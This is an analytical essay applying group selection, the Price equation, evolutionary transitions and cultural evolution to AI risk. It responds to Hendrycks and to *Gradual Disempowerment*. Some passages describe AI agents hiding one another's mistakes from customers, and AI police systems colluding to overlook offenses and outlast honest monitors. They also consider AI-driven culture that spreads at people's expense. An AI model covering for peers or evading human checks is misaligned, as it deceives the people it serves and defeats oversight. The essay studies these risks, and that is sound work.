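In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can favor helping people because a single failure stops every copy in a lineage, so the copies survive or die out as a group. Biologists have argued since the 1960s over whether selection among groups can make their members cooperate when each member would do better by cheating. If it can, line 5 of Hendrycks's argument needs qualifying, because selection would not favor selfishness in every population of AI systems.

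### The dispute over group selection

In 1962 the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals breed less when food is short, because groups that overbreed starve. The American biologist George Williams objected in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that a bird that raised an extra chick would leave more young than its neighbors, so restraint would disappear from the group long before the group starved. Williams accepted that groups could be selected in principle but thought the effect was nearly always too weak to matter. He also warned against mistaking a by-product for a group adaptation. A herd of deer may outrun wolves only because each deer is fast, not because any feature evolved for the herd's benefit.

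W. D. Hamilton had already explained much altruism by kinship. Under his 1964 rule, a gene for helping spreads if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper. In 1975 he reworked the theory with the Price equation, which separates the effects of selection and transmission on a population's change, and applied the equation to both groups and the individuals within them. He concluded that kinship matters because it directs help toward other carriers of the gene, and that anything else that brings altruists together would work as well.

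The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson revived group selection in *Unto Others* (1998). They accused their opponents of overlooking it by averaging across groups. Altruists can do worse than their neighbors in every group and still do best when offspring are added up across all groups. A biologist who looks only at that total may conclude that altruism benefits the individual. Sober and Wilson's best evidence came from a test that Williams himself had proposed. Selection among groups should favor mothers who have more daughters than sons, since daughters make a group grow faster. Williams thought that the sexes were generally about equal in number, but Hamilton described many insects and mites that have far more daughters. Williams later accepted that only selection among groups could favor this bias.

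### The two-level Price equation

Suppose there are two groups of ten AI agents, one with eight cooperators and the other with two. Cooperators spend time passing useful findings to their group. An agent's fitness, meaning the number of copies of it running in the next round, is 1 + 5p, where p is the share of cooperators in its group. Cooperators' fitness is 0.5 lower than this because sharing takes time.

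| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Average fitness of cooperators | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Average fitness of the others | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Cooperators after one round | 36 of 46 (78%) | 3 of 19 (16%) | 39 of 65 (60%) |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises from 50% to 60% overall, because Group A grows much faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

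To separate the two effects, treat each group as one type in the Price equation. The transmission term then records how each group's average changes, and a second use of the equation inside each group breaks that change down further. If every copy is exact and the groups start at the same size, the result is

Δz̄ = Cov(W,Z)/w̄ + E[Covₖ(w,z)]/w̄

Here z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for any other agent, Z is a group's average z, and W is its average fitness. Covₖ is the covariance among the members of group k. The first term measures selection among groups and the second measures selection within them. In the example, W is 4.6 in Group A and 1.9 in Group B, so w̄ is 3.25. Cov(W,Z) is 0.405, which contributes +0.125 to the change. The covariance within each group is −0.08, which contributes −0.025, so the total change is +0.10.

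The gain doesn't last if the groups stay separate. Cooperators rise to about 71% of all agents after three rounds and stay there for one more, but by then nearly every agent belongs to Group A, so selection between groups has little left to act on. The cooperators' share of Group A keeps falling, and after twelve rounds they make up less than half of all agents again and are still declining.

Mixing all the agents and dividing them into new groups helps cooperators only if similar agents tend to end up together. In random groups of ten, a cooperator raises p by a tenth and gets back 0.5, exactly what it gives up by cooperating. In a large population, cooperators would therefore on average neither gain nor lose. In random groups of twenty, they would get back only 0.25 and would decline. *Evolutionary Connectionism* lists features of a population that change how likely individuals are to meet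 others of their own kind, including how many individuals found a group, how long they stay together and how far they disperse. Groups founded by one or two individuals differ widely by chance alone. Cooperation can also last if successful groups split and their offshoots replace failing groups, because each split into small groups creates new differences between groups.

### Kin selection and multilevel selection

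Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average cooperator in the example belongs to a group with 68% cooperators, and the average non-cooperator to one with 32%. The difference, 0.36, serves as r, though the agents need not share an ancestor. Multiplying r by the benefit of 5 gives 1.8, which exceeds the cost of 0.5, so cooperation increases. The margin of 1.3 equals the difference between the two average fitnesses in the table. Kin selection splits this total into a benefit and a cost, whereas multilevel selection splits it into effects among and within groups. Most theorists regard the two accounts as equivalent in this sense.

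In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the ant specialist E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that Hamilton's kin selection approach was unnecessary. They wrote that ordinary models of natural selection in structured populations could explain insect societies, while Hamilton's approach worked only under restrictive assumptions. The next year, 137 researchers signed a reply arguing that Hamilton's theory is as general as natural selection itself and had correctly predicted facts about animals, such as when ant workers raise more sisters than brothers.

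Much of this dispute is about what b and c mean. If they are statistical averages for the population at hand, the rule always holds, but their values may change whenever the population does. If they are fixed payoffs, the simple rule can fail when contributions don't simply add together. For instance, a tenth cooperator might add nothing unless the other nine are already working together. Matthijs van Veelen, the critic of the Price equation, therefore denies that we can learn much about particular models from the general equivalence.

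The two-level equation has a fault of its own, which Samir Okasha discusses in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). Suppose fast agents have fitness 2 and slow ones 1, whatever group they are in. A group with eight fast agents still grows faster than a group with two, so the equation shows selection among groups even though only individual speed affects fitness, as in Williams's example of the herd of deer. A regression that includes both an agent's own trait and its group's average would correctly give the group no effect here, though Okasha shows that this method misleads in other cases.

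Okasha also uses a distinction that the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew between two meanings of group fitness. A group may be fit in the sense that its members leave many offspring, as in the example, or in the sense that it leaves many offspring groups. A company that runs more agents every year is fit in the first sense, but it is fit in the second only if it gives rise to other companies like it.

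### Selection among human cultures

People cooperate with strangers far more than other primates do, and kinship can't easily explain why. Selection among groups for altruistic genes is also an unlikely explanation, because migration and marriage keep neighboring groups genetically alike. Culture may keep them more distinct, since newcomers often adopt local customs. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that differences between neighboring countries accounted for about 8% of the variation in answers to a values survey, but only about 0.5% of genetic variation.

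Richerson and colleagues (2016) included this comparison in a long argument for cultural group selection in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They described how a group's customs can spread when the group defeats its neighbors, attracts migrants, or does so well that others imitate it. In the nineteenth century, for example, the Nuer of what is now South Sudan expanded into Dinka territory and absorbed some of the Dinka. The Nuer could raise larger war parties, apparently because their marriage payments tied more kin together.

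Conquest seems to spread customs slowly. From records of warfare in New Guinea, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995 that a useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by the extinction of groups. That rate could account for the growth of large societies over thousands of years, but not for social changes within a lifetime. Imitation is faster, but people who study a successful neighbor and copy what seems to work are choosing with a purpose, which brings the process closer to guided variation.

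The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects most of this. In "The False Allure of Group Selection" (2012), he argues that an expanding empire isn't replicating, and that its institutions come from people's plans rather than blind mutations. He adds that people mostly cooperate for reputation, reciprocal favors or fear of punishment, and that rulers often force or trick soldiers into sacrifice. Others object that differences between groups may not be cultural. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace found in 2011 that cooperation varied about as much among villages of one Indian people, the Pahari Korwa, as it had among whole societies in earlier studies, and they attributed much of the variation to local ecology and demography.

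Pinker is right that many cases described as "group selection" are just ordinary history. His objection about planning is weaker, since a planned custom can still spread because groups that have it prosper. Competition between groups has plausibly shaped some human institutions, but the evidence does not show that competition usually produces cooperation. In the Nuer case, cooperation within the winning group helped it take land and cattle from outsiders.

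### What the groups are in AI

AI systems belong to several kinds of group at once, and selection may favor different behavior in each.

| Group | Inherited differences among members | How it gains on other groups | Where people stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | None in the weights, some in prompts | Customers run more copies | Outside, as customers |
| A model family | Moderate, across sizes and versions | Developers build more on it | Outside, as designers |
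| A company and its agents | Large | Sales, takeovers, imitation by rivals | Inside, as staff and owners |
| A state | Very large | War, trade, imitation by other states | Inside, as citizens |

Copies of one model are the extreme case. If they run on the same weights and instructions, they have no inherited differences, so r is 1 and selection within the group cannot favor cheating. Any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper can then spread. This is a better starting point for cooperation than almost any animal has, and it counts against a simple version of line 5. Cooperation can break down if customers fine-tune copies separately or give them rival instructions, because the group then contains variants that compete.

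But the equation includes only effects on fitness within the population of AI agents. In the two-group example, "cooperation" could mean hiding a fellow agent's mistakes from the customer. This takes the helper some time but wins the group more contracts as long as customers don't find out. Every number would stay the same, and the share of agents that cover for one another would still rise from 50% to 60%. The customers' losses would affect the result only if cheated customers ran fewer copies of the agents that had cheated them.

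Companies and states look more promising because people are members of them. A state that neglects its citizens may lose workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so competition between states can favor those that look after their citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this protection depends on states needing people's labor and may weaken as AI replaces it. In multilevel terms, people would still belong to the group but would no longer affect how well it does.

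### AI systems that police one another

Hendrycks proposes in his 2023 paper that cooperative AI systems could join forces to restrain selfish ones. The coalition would be stronger than every possible offender, so no single system would need to be. Thomas Hobbes gave a similar reason for having a state.

Honeybees provide a precedent. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs that would develop into males, and other workers eat nearly all of these. Francis Ratnieks showed in 1988 why selection can favor this behavior. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker is therefore more closely related to the queen's sons than to the average fellow worker's sons, so the worker passes on more of her genes by destroying her half-sisters' eggs.

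Policing can reverse selection inside a group. In the earlier example, non-cooperators had an advantage of 0.5 over cooperators in the same group. If they each lose 0.7 to policing, cooperators do better. But if agents that police lose 0.1 by doing so, agents that cooperate and leave policing to others do better still. Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson modelled this problem in 2003 and found that fairly weak selection among groups can keep policing going, because police have little to do and lose little by it once offenders are rare. AI developers can avoid the problem by paying for the police systems themselves.

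It is harder to make sure that the police would catch offenses against people. Bees destroy eggs because of whose genes the eggs contain, not to help the beekeeper. A police system built from the same model as the offender might share its faults. Three independent inspectors that each miss 20% of offenses would together miss only 0.8%, but three copies with identical blind spots would still miss 20%. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own writing above other writing that human judges considered equally good, a bias that would make a model a poor judge of its copies.

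The coalition also needs something to keep its policing honest. If people keep the police systems that report the most confirmed offenses, selection favors vigilance. But if the systems decide among themselves which of them continue, a group that overlooks its members' offenses could outlast one that reports them. Hendrycks's proposal therefore seems useful while people can check the police systems and replace them. As a substitute for human control, it assumes that the strongest coalition will care about people, which contradicts line 5.

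### What a major transition requires

Policing also helps explain how groups can become individuals. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter on the history of intelligence, recounts the list, which runs from the first molecules enclosed in compartments, through complex cells and sex, to human societies with language. Typically, entities that had reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, the parts divided the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appeared.

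*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports the common criticism that the eight transitions don't belong together. The step to human societies, for example, fails the test of reproduction because people in societies still have children of their own. Many biologists have therefore narrowed the subject to transitions in individuality, in which a group becomes an individual. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* defines an individual as something whose parts depend on one another, work together toward common reproductive goals, and have little conflict among themselves. Cancer violates the last condition in an animal, because a line of cells multiplies at the expense of the body.

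Transitions come in two forms. In a fraternal transition, relatives stay together, as when single cells gave rise to animals. In an egalitarian transition, different kinds of organism unite. Complex cells arose this way when one microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary microbiologist Paul Rainey points to a puzzle about how such transitions begin. Selection can act on groups as individuals only if the groups vary, reproduce and have offspring groups that resemble them, so selection among groups can't explain how groups came to reproduce in the first place. Rainey thinks the environment can make groups reproduce before they have evolved to do so, an idea he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines bacteria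 that form mats around reeds in a pond. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, and when one mat sinks, a cell from another drifts over and founds a replacement. Mats now leave offspring mats, although no bacterium has evolved to do any of this, and the mats whose cells hold together longest leave the most.

His laboratory tested a simple version with two strains of bacteria that differed mainly in glowing red or green. The researchers put equal mixtures in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the wells and started two new ones from each remaining well, using a sample of about 100 cells for each. In one treatment they chose the surviving wells at random. The green bacteria grew slightly faster, and after 35 rounds they had taken over every well. In the other treatment they kept the wells closest to an even mixture, which glowed yellow, and the mixtures survived.

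Selection among wells had outweighed selection among cells, just as selection among groups did in the example with 20 agents. This happened in the wells because the researchers kept founding new ones and discarding old ones. Rainey expects that bacteria under such a regime would eventually evolve their own ways of keeping the mixture even. In the mathematical models he cites, offspring groups still resemble their parents after the scaffold is gone, but the 35 rounds in the laboratory did not demonstrate this.

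Human societies lack most of what the wells had. The idea that society is an organism goes back at least to the philosopher Herbert Spencer, and according to *Human societal development*, some scientists have suggested since the 1990s that people are becoming parts of a higher individual. Rainey disagrees. One society may replace another, he writes, as grey squirrels replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but it doesn't leave offspring societies the way a beehive leaves offspring hives. Turning human groups into such units would take rules that confined marriage to the group, banned migration and forced successful groups to split, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce them. Groups could become individuals without such rules if most people became sterile workers, as in a beehive, but he calls this an "infinitely remote possibility" and says the reality would be "truly horrific".

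### Whether AI is a new transition

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that AI capable of Darwinian evolution could bring "Life 2.0", a change in the units and material of evolution. In the announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a major transition in which such systems "replace or at least dominate humans".

According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, The Brighter Side of News' popular account of the paper, Müller and colleagues see early signs of a transition in AI's growing complexity, in new ways of passing on traits by merging models, and in teams of agents that work as larger units. They also name two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain the machines and developers' deployment rules limit open-ended evolution. The article in Open Forum responds that similar changes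 happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a transition.

Teams of agents are the weakest of the three signs. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026) distinguishes a physiological unit, which functions as a whole, from an evolutionary unit, on which selection acts. A team in which one agent plans, another writes code and a third tests it is a reasonable example of a physiological unit. But if the developer can replace any of the three with a better model, the agents have no shared reproductive fate. The team would be closer to an evolutionary unit if companies copied, kept or dropped it only as a whole.

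The warning about replacement fits the 1995 idea of a transition better than the later one. Self-reproducing AI would store and transmit information in a new way, which was Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's main criterion. The later idea requires a larger individual to form, and AI driving people out would not by itself create one, any more than the grey squirrels did. Replacement would be just as bad whether or not it counted as a transition, but the distinction affects the evidence, because the earlier transitions in individuality can't show how likely replacement is.

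Antikythera uses the term even more freely, counting farming, cities and the industrial revolution as transitions and describing AI as a partnership of people and machines. It argues mainly from dependence, claiming that modern city dwellers could no more survive without electronics than a cell could survive outside the body. The dependence is real, but power stations do not reproduce when their customers do, and a family can move to a city with a different grid. A mitochondrion can't move to another cell, so its success is tied to that of the cell it lives in.

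### People and AI as one individual

Rainey argues that it would take surprisingly little for a person and an AI device together to pass the test of reproduction. Suppose a law required everyone to carry a personal AI device, and required parents to copy what their devices had learned onto new ones for their children. Families would then differ in their combination of person and device, children would inherit from both, and some combinations would have more children than others, so selection could act on the pair. Something like this already happens when parents hand down phones along with their apps and subscriptions.

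A hammer also changes its owner's life and can pass to the next generation, but Rainey thinks AI is different because it learns from its owner and responds. He expects people and devices to become more dependent on each other over time, until the law is no longer needed. He also worries that a government or religious group could tamper with what children inherit.

The main difficulty is that a company can update every family's device overnight, which is horizontal transmission on a very large scale. Yearly updates, like repeated redesigns of a model, could erase most of the differences between families' devices within one human generation. Selection on pairs would then have little variation to act on, apart from differences between the people. Rainey's law would have to restrict updates as well as require copying, and customers and manufacturers would both have reasons to resist that.

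Rainey (2026) widens the argument in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. An autogenic transition begins with something a lineage produced from within itself, rather than with a partner from outside. Most such products never become individuals or parts of new ones. A duplicated gene remains part of the organism, and a tool remains part of its surroundings. Transmissible cancers show that a product can become a lineage in its own right. One tumor that dogs pass on by mating has outlived the dog in which it began by thousands of years. Rainey proposes that a product might instead become part of how its makers reproduce. People could easily miss this happening with AI because they are used to thinking of it as a tool.

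He describes three routes. In the first, a lasting AI system shapes people's lives without reproducing, and so affects who has more children. This influences human evolution but creates no new individual. In the second, AI systems reproduce independently and enter a partnership with people, much as separate microbes once did with each other. The third is the inherited device. Müller and colleagues fear the independent reproduction that the second route requires, and say people must keep absolute control over AI's reproduction. Such control would block the second route but not the third, because there people do the copying themselves.

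Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna gives three conditions for the second route. The partners must be bound to each other, the pairs must form lines of parents and offspring, and greater dependence must make membership more advantageous. An AI system that can serve a million users and leave any of them meets none of these conditions with any particular person.

Companies are the most realistic case in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. They vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system stored a company's procedures, knowledge and ways of making decisions, someone could copy the system, hire new staff and have a second company much like the first. Competition could then favor the combinations of business and AI that leave the most descendants, and companies would keep the employees who comply with the system. Franchises already come close, since a new branch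 of a restaurant chain follows the same manual as the old ones and its managers hire people who will follow it. AI could make such copying cheaper and extend it to work that no manual can describe, such as negotiating with suppliers.

Rainey warns that the original lineage may not control the new individual. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, and people could likewise end up essential but subordinate. A cell that loses its mitochondria usually dies, and mitochondria reproduce only with the cell, so selection on cells tends to preserve them. A company, by contrast, can replace an employee with another person or a machine, and employees have children outside the company. Employees would keep more freedom than mitochondria, but selection among companies may protect them less.

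The Max Planck Society, to which Rainey's institute belongs, says that the paper does not predict a transition and only clarifies how one could be recognised. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a person and an AI system could become one evolutionary individual without becoming one mind. Similarly, a hive can reproduce as a unit although each bee has its own brain. Becoming one mind would take a further kind of organization.

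## Culture that spreads at its carriers' expense

Habits and beliefs are less closely tied to the people who hold them than mitochondria are to their cells. A woman with no children can still persuade her friends to live as she does, and if enough of them do, childlessness will become more common.

Dual-inheritance theory, the joint study of genes and culture, describes when culture can spread at its carriers' expense. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman worked out much of the mathematics in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981). Their models included oblique transmission, in which people learn from teachers and other adults who are not their parents. According to *Light Will be Thrown* (2016), they found that a trait spreads slowly if each person teaches one or a few others, and much faster if one person teaches many.

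Learning from strangers can lower a person's number of children, so it is puzzling that natural selection allowed it. Boyd and Richerson answer that, on average, it raises that number. Someone who copies only their parents will miss useful techniques that other people discover.

### Whom and what people copy

Dual-inheritance theorists usually distinguish three biases in what people copy. One of them, **content bias**, leads people to adopt the variants they like best. *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection* (2014) fitted models to experiments in which people developed signs to communicate with one another. Including some content bias improved the fit for 95% of the data sets, although the statistical evidence for it was strong in only 37%. People mostly kept using their own sign until they came across a better one.

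**Prestige bias** is a tendency to copy people of high status. Boyd and Richerson point out that it is easier to see who is successful than why. Learners therefore copy useless habits along with useful ones. Joseph Henrich and James Broesch found that Fijian villagers known for growing yams also got requests for advice about fishing.

**Conformist bias** is a tendency to copy the majority more often than its size alone would explain. If 70% of people use chopsticks, someone who copies a random person has a 70% chance of using them too, and a conformist has a higher chance. In Boyd and Richerson's model, each learner observes three people. Let p be the share of the population with variant A, and let D, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the bias. The adoption probabilities below follow *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*.

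| The three people observed | How often this happens | Chance that the learner adopts A |
|---|---|---|
| Three with A | p³ | 1 |
| Two with A, one with B | 3p²(1−p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| One with A, two with B | 3p(1−p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| Three with B | (1−p)³ | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns row by row and adding the results gives the share with A in the next generation:

p′ = p + Dp(1−p)(2p−1)

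The added part is positive when A is in the majority and negative when it is in the minority. If D is 0.5, a variant held by 70% of people rises to 74.2%, and one held by 10% falls to 6.4%. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a slightly different formula and shows that even a weak conformist bias eventually spreads the most common variant to the whole population.

According to *Conformity in mate choice*, the formula can't reproduce the sharp responses that experimenters have observed when a majority is only slightly above half, because it assumes that each learner sees just three people. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* argues that we can't tell from the pattern of a trait's spread whether conformity caused it. *Cultural Evolution* reports that the philosopher Tim Lewens thinks the case for conformist bias is weaker than it first appears.

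### When a costly trait can spread

Suppose that carriers of a trait have a fraction s fewer children than other people, who exactly replace themselves. Children always take the trait from their parents, and each carrier in the new generation then converts c other people. While the trait is rare, the number of carriers multiplies in each generation by

(1 − s)(1 + c)

The trait spreads if this is greater than 1. With s at 0.2, a thousand carriers leave 800 in the next generation. Those 800 have to make more than 200 converts, so c must be greater than 0.25. If c is 0.3, there are 1,040 carriers after one generation.

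A trait with these values ends up in the whole population, even if conversions become rarer as fewer people remain to convert. Everyone then has a fifth fewer children than they need to replace themselves, and the population shrinks to about a tenth of its former size in ten generations. Selection among individuals can't reverse the decline, because nobody is left without the trait.

The order of events matters too, because if the older generation makes the converts, carriers multiply by 1 − s + c, and c only has to exceed s. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had an s of 1 and still grew to several thousand members in nineteenth-century America by converting adults and taking in orphans. A celibate sect lasts only while each member brings in at least one other, and today only a handful of Shakers remain.

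Conformity makes it harder for a trait that harms its carriers to start spreading. In Boyd and Richerson's formula, a rare variant loses a share D of its carriers in each generation. If D is 0.1, the multiplier becomes (1 − s)(1 + c)(0.9), and with s at 0.2, c has to exceed about 0.39 for the trait to spread. Once most people have the trait, conformity makes it harder to abandon.

### Falling birth rates

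Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman applied this reasoning to Italy, where women went from having about five children to having about two. Neither genes nor transmission from mother to daughter can explain the change, because women with more children would have passed on more copies of their genes and raised more daughters who shared their preference. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman concluded that women had learned from their peers and from older women outside the family. They also showed that women had to be willing to adopt the preference for small families while few people around them held it, since following the local majority would not have been enough.

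Boyd and Richerson suggest why postponing children might spread as a practice even though people who do it have fewer children. They can spend longer in education and are more likely to become teachers, officials and managers. These jobs give them more pupils and subordinates, and prestige bias leads others to copy them.

Several findings fit this kind of explanation. Princeton University's European Fertility Project, completed in the 1980s, found that birth rates began to fall at similar times in provinces that shared a language, even when they differed greatly in wealth. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea reported in 2012 that Brazilian women had fewer children once their area could receive a television network whose soap operas mostly featured women with one child or none.

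Economists can explain much of the decline in fertility without prestige or conformity. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births, and schooling makes each child more expensive. In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson studied records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants, and found that small families produced richer and better-educated descendants, but fewer of them. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by some evolutionary biologists, that small families are a good reproductive strategy because richer children may leave more grandchildren. Low fertility therefore looks like an example of a trait that spreads while lowering reproduction, although it remains unsettled how much of the spread was imitation and how much was a sensible response to new circumstances.

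Lower fertility is a poor example of harm, however, because many women wanted fewer children and lived better as a result. A trait can reduce its carriers' reproduction without making their lives worse. Smoking, by contrast, harms people but has little effect on how many children they have, since it kills mostly after they have had them. Arguments about AI mostly concern people's welfare and power, so a model based on the number of children people have can only show how a trait that harms them in other ways might also spread.

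### What keeps harmful ideas in check

Evolutionary psychologists put more weight on the preferences that people inherit. A recipe that tastes of soap won't spread widely, even if a famous cook promotes it. But a preference that evolved in one environment can be harmful in another. The taste for fat, for example, is harmful now that fatty food is cheap. Evolved tastes limit which ideas spread, but they don't ensure that those ideas are good for anyone. An AI system that tested thousands of messages might find weaknesses that no advertiser has noticed.

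The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most writers on propaganda assume, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Nazi radio broadcasts, for example, increased antisemitism mainly where it was already strong, and seem to have backfired where it was weak. Mercier also thinks that many false beliefs have little effect on what people do. In 2016 a rumor spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding abused children. One believer went there with a gun, but most did nothing, and some left the restaurant a bad review.

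Mercier's evidence is a good reason to doubt that clever wording alone can make people believe any claim at all. It is less reassuring about sources that have earned people's trust. Someone whose chatbot has been right about tax forms and cooking times for a year can reasonably trust it about politics, where its errors are harder to spot.

### Machines as part of culture

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how AI affects variation, transmission and selection in culture. Its clearest example of variation is the board game Go. In its 2016 victory over the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose quickly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and developed others that neither people nor the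 program had played before.

Chatbots transmit culture when they teach, summarize and translate. They may help preserve a dying language, but they may also garble it if their command of it is poor. Recommendation algorithms help select which culture spreads, and several have effects similar to those of the human biases. Ranking by popularity favors what is already common, as conformity does. Twitter's feature for suggesting whom to follow benefited already popular users most.

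People also select among machines by rating their answers and choosing which machines to use. Brinkmann and colleagues conjecture that this selection could spread "highly believable myths". *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a loop in which human preferences shape language models, which then influence people on a large scale.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argued in 2025 that large models are cultural technologies, more like markets or the printing press than like intelligent agents. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) adopts this view but predicts that AI will create new evolutionary dynamics as well as speed up the old ones. The printing press is not an entirely reassuring precedent, since it helped spread the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century manual for hunting witches. Unlike a press, which prints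 what people give it, a language model also rewrites what it passes on, so it has more influence over which version survives.

### The cultural argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether machine culture will be good for people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. Their argument about culture has roughly six steps.

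1. Cultural variants differ in how well they spread, and some spread although they harm people.
2. Until now, people have had to remember variants, act on them and pass them on. Variants that ruined too many of their carriers therefore tended to disappear.
3. AI systems are taking over more of this work as writers, teachers and companions, and may become an audience for one another.
4. The success of a variant will then depend less on how well its human carriers do, and more on what AI systems keep and pass on.
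5. AI can produce and spread variants faster than people can, which leaves less time for customs and laws to adapt.
6. Culture shapes what people want, so they may vote and pay for changes that reduce their own influence.

Jan Kulveit illustrates steps 2 and 4 in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, the ancestors would return and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Kulveit says the belief died with the community it destroyed, and compares it to a disease that kills its hosts before they can infect many others.

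He adds that this limit fails when a disease lives mainly in another species. The chytrid fungus, for example, can wipe out one amphibian species because it lives on in others. If ideas spread mainly between AI systems, human deaths might not slow that spread either.

Suppose, in the simple model, that a belief makes everyone who holds it childless. If only believers can pass it on, and each converts fewer than one other person on average, it dies out. If chatbots instead persuade 5% of every new generation, it continues at 5% indefinitely. So Kulveit is right that AI could keep a belief alive however much the belief harmed the people who held it. But the share of people harmed stays at 5% unless the chatbots become more persuasive, and the calculation gives no reason to expect them to promote this belief over a harmless one.

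A commenter on the essay similarly objects that ideas that no longer depend on human survival would probably become indifferent to people, not hostile, just as most animal viruses never harm anybody. Kulveit thinks mass self-destruction is less likely than ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading those ideas through AI. The second danger is more plausible because selection would directly favor the exploitation.

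The Xhosa case is also weaker evidence for step 2 than it seems. Another commenter points out that there are more than nine million Xhosa today, so the people survived. The prophecy also failed visibly when the ancestors did not return, so survivors had a reason to abandon it. People could still notice a failed prediction if AI systems had spread it, but they couldn't test a belief this way if it made no clear predictions.

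### Whether human demand is enough protection

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that culture has had to stay within limits that kept people alive and productive, and that these limits may disappear. He doubts that disaster would follow. Even if AI produces most culture, he argues, producers will have to supply what people want as long as people still own most of the wealth. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who choose better and flourish. In 2023, Mercier, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay made the related argument that cheaper production won't greatly increase how much misinformation people consume, because demand was already the main limit.

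A reply in the comments on *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* is that money doesn't protect people from ideas that change what they want to buy. The writer adds that this wouldn't take superhuman persuasion. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, used ordinary means to persuade many people to give away money and change careers, and advanced AI systems could presumably do at least as well.

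The reply shows that Davidson can't treat demand as independent of supply. But many of the people MacAskill persuaded had read the arguments and would still endorse their choice, so the example doesn't show that ideas can easily turn people against their own interests. Davidson's point about copying those who flourish holds best when harm appears quickly. Doctors, film stars and athletes smoked for decades before the damage was obvious, and prestige bias helped cigarettes spread.

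Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, possibly with AI's help. He thinks the danger is much greater if AI systems are misaligned, pursuing aims their developers did not intend, or if people have already lost their wealth and legal protection. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another, so they would not treat that wealth as secure. Much of the disagreement about culture is therefore about whether people keep their property and votes.

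Critics have also asked for concrete cases. Kulveit suggests, among others, people who come to see AI as humanity's rightful successor and give it their resources, and people who withdraw into machines that keep them permanently happy. One commenter answers that many people will waste their wealth whatever happens, and that these cases differ from other poor choices only in degree. Another guesses that mild versions are likely, but that the chance of an existentially bad one is about 10% if trustworthy AI advisers are available. This guess suggests that the quality of the advice may matter more than the speed of cultural evolution.

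### Experiments on machines and human culture

The best controlled evidence on transmission concerns problem solving. In a 2022 experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, people copied an unintuitive but better strategy that an AI system had found. But the effect was short-lived, and later learners did not adopt the strategy, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*.

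*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), from the same institute, reports more lasting success. It combined a transmission experiment with a simulation and found that human populations could learn and preserve machine discoveries, provided that people could learn the strategy, pass it on, and recognize that it worked better. The results suggest that people can filter what machines offer when success is easy to see, but people get much less feedback on a political opinion or a style of friendship.

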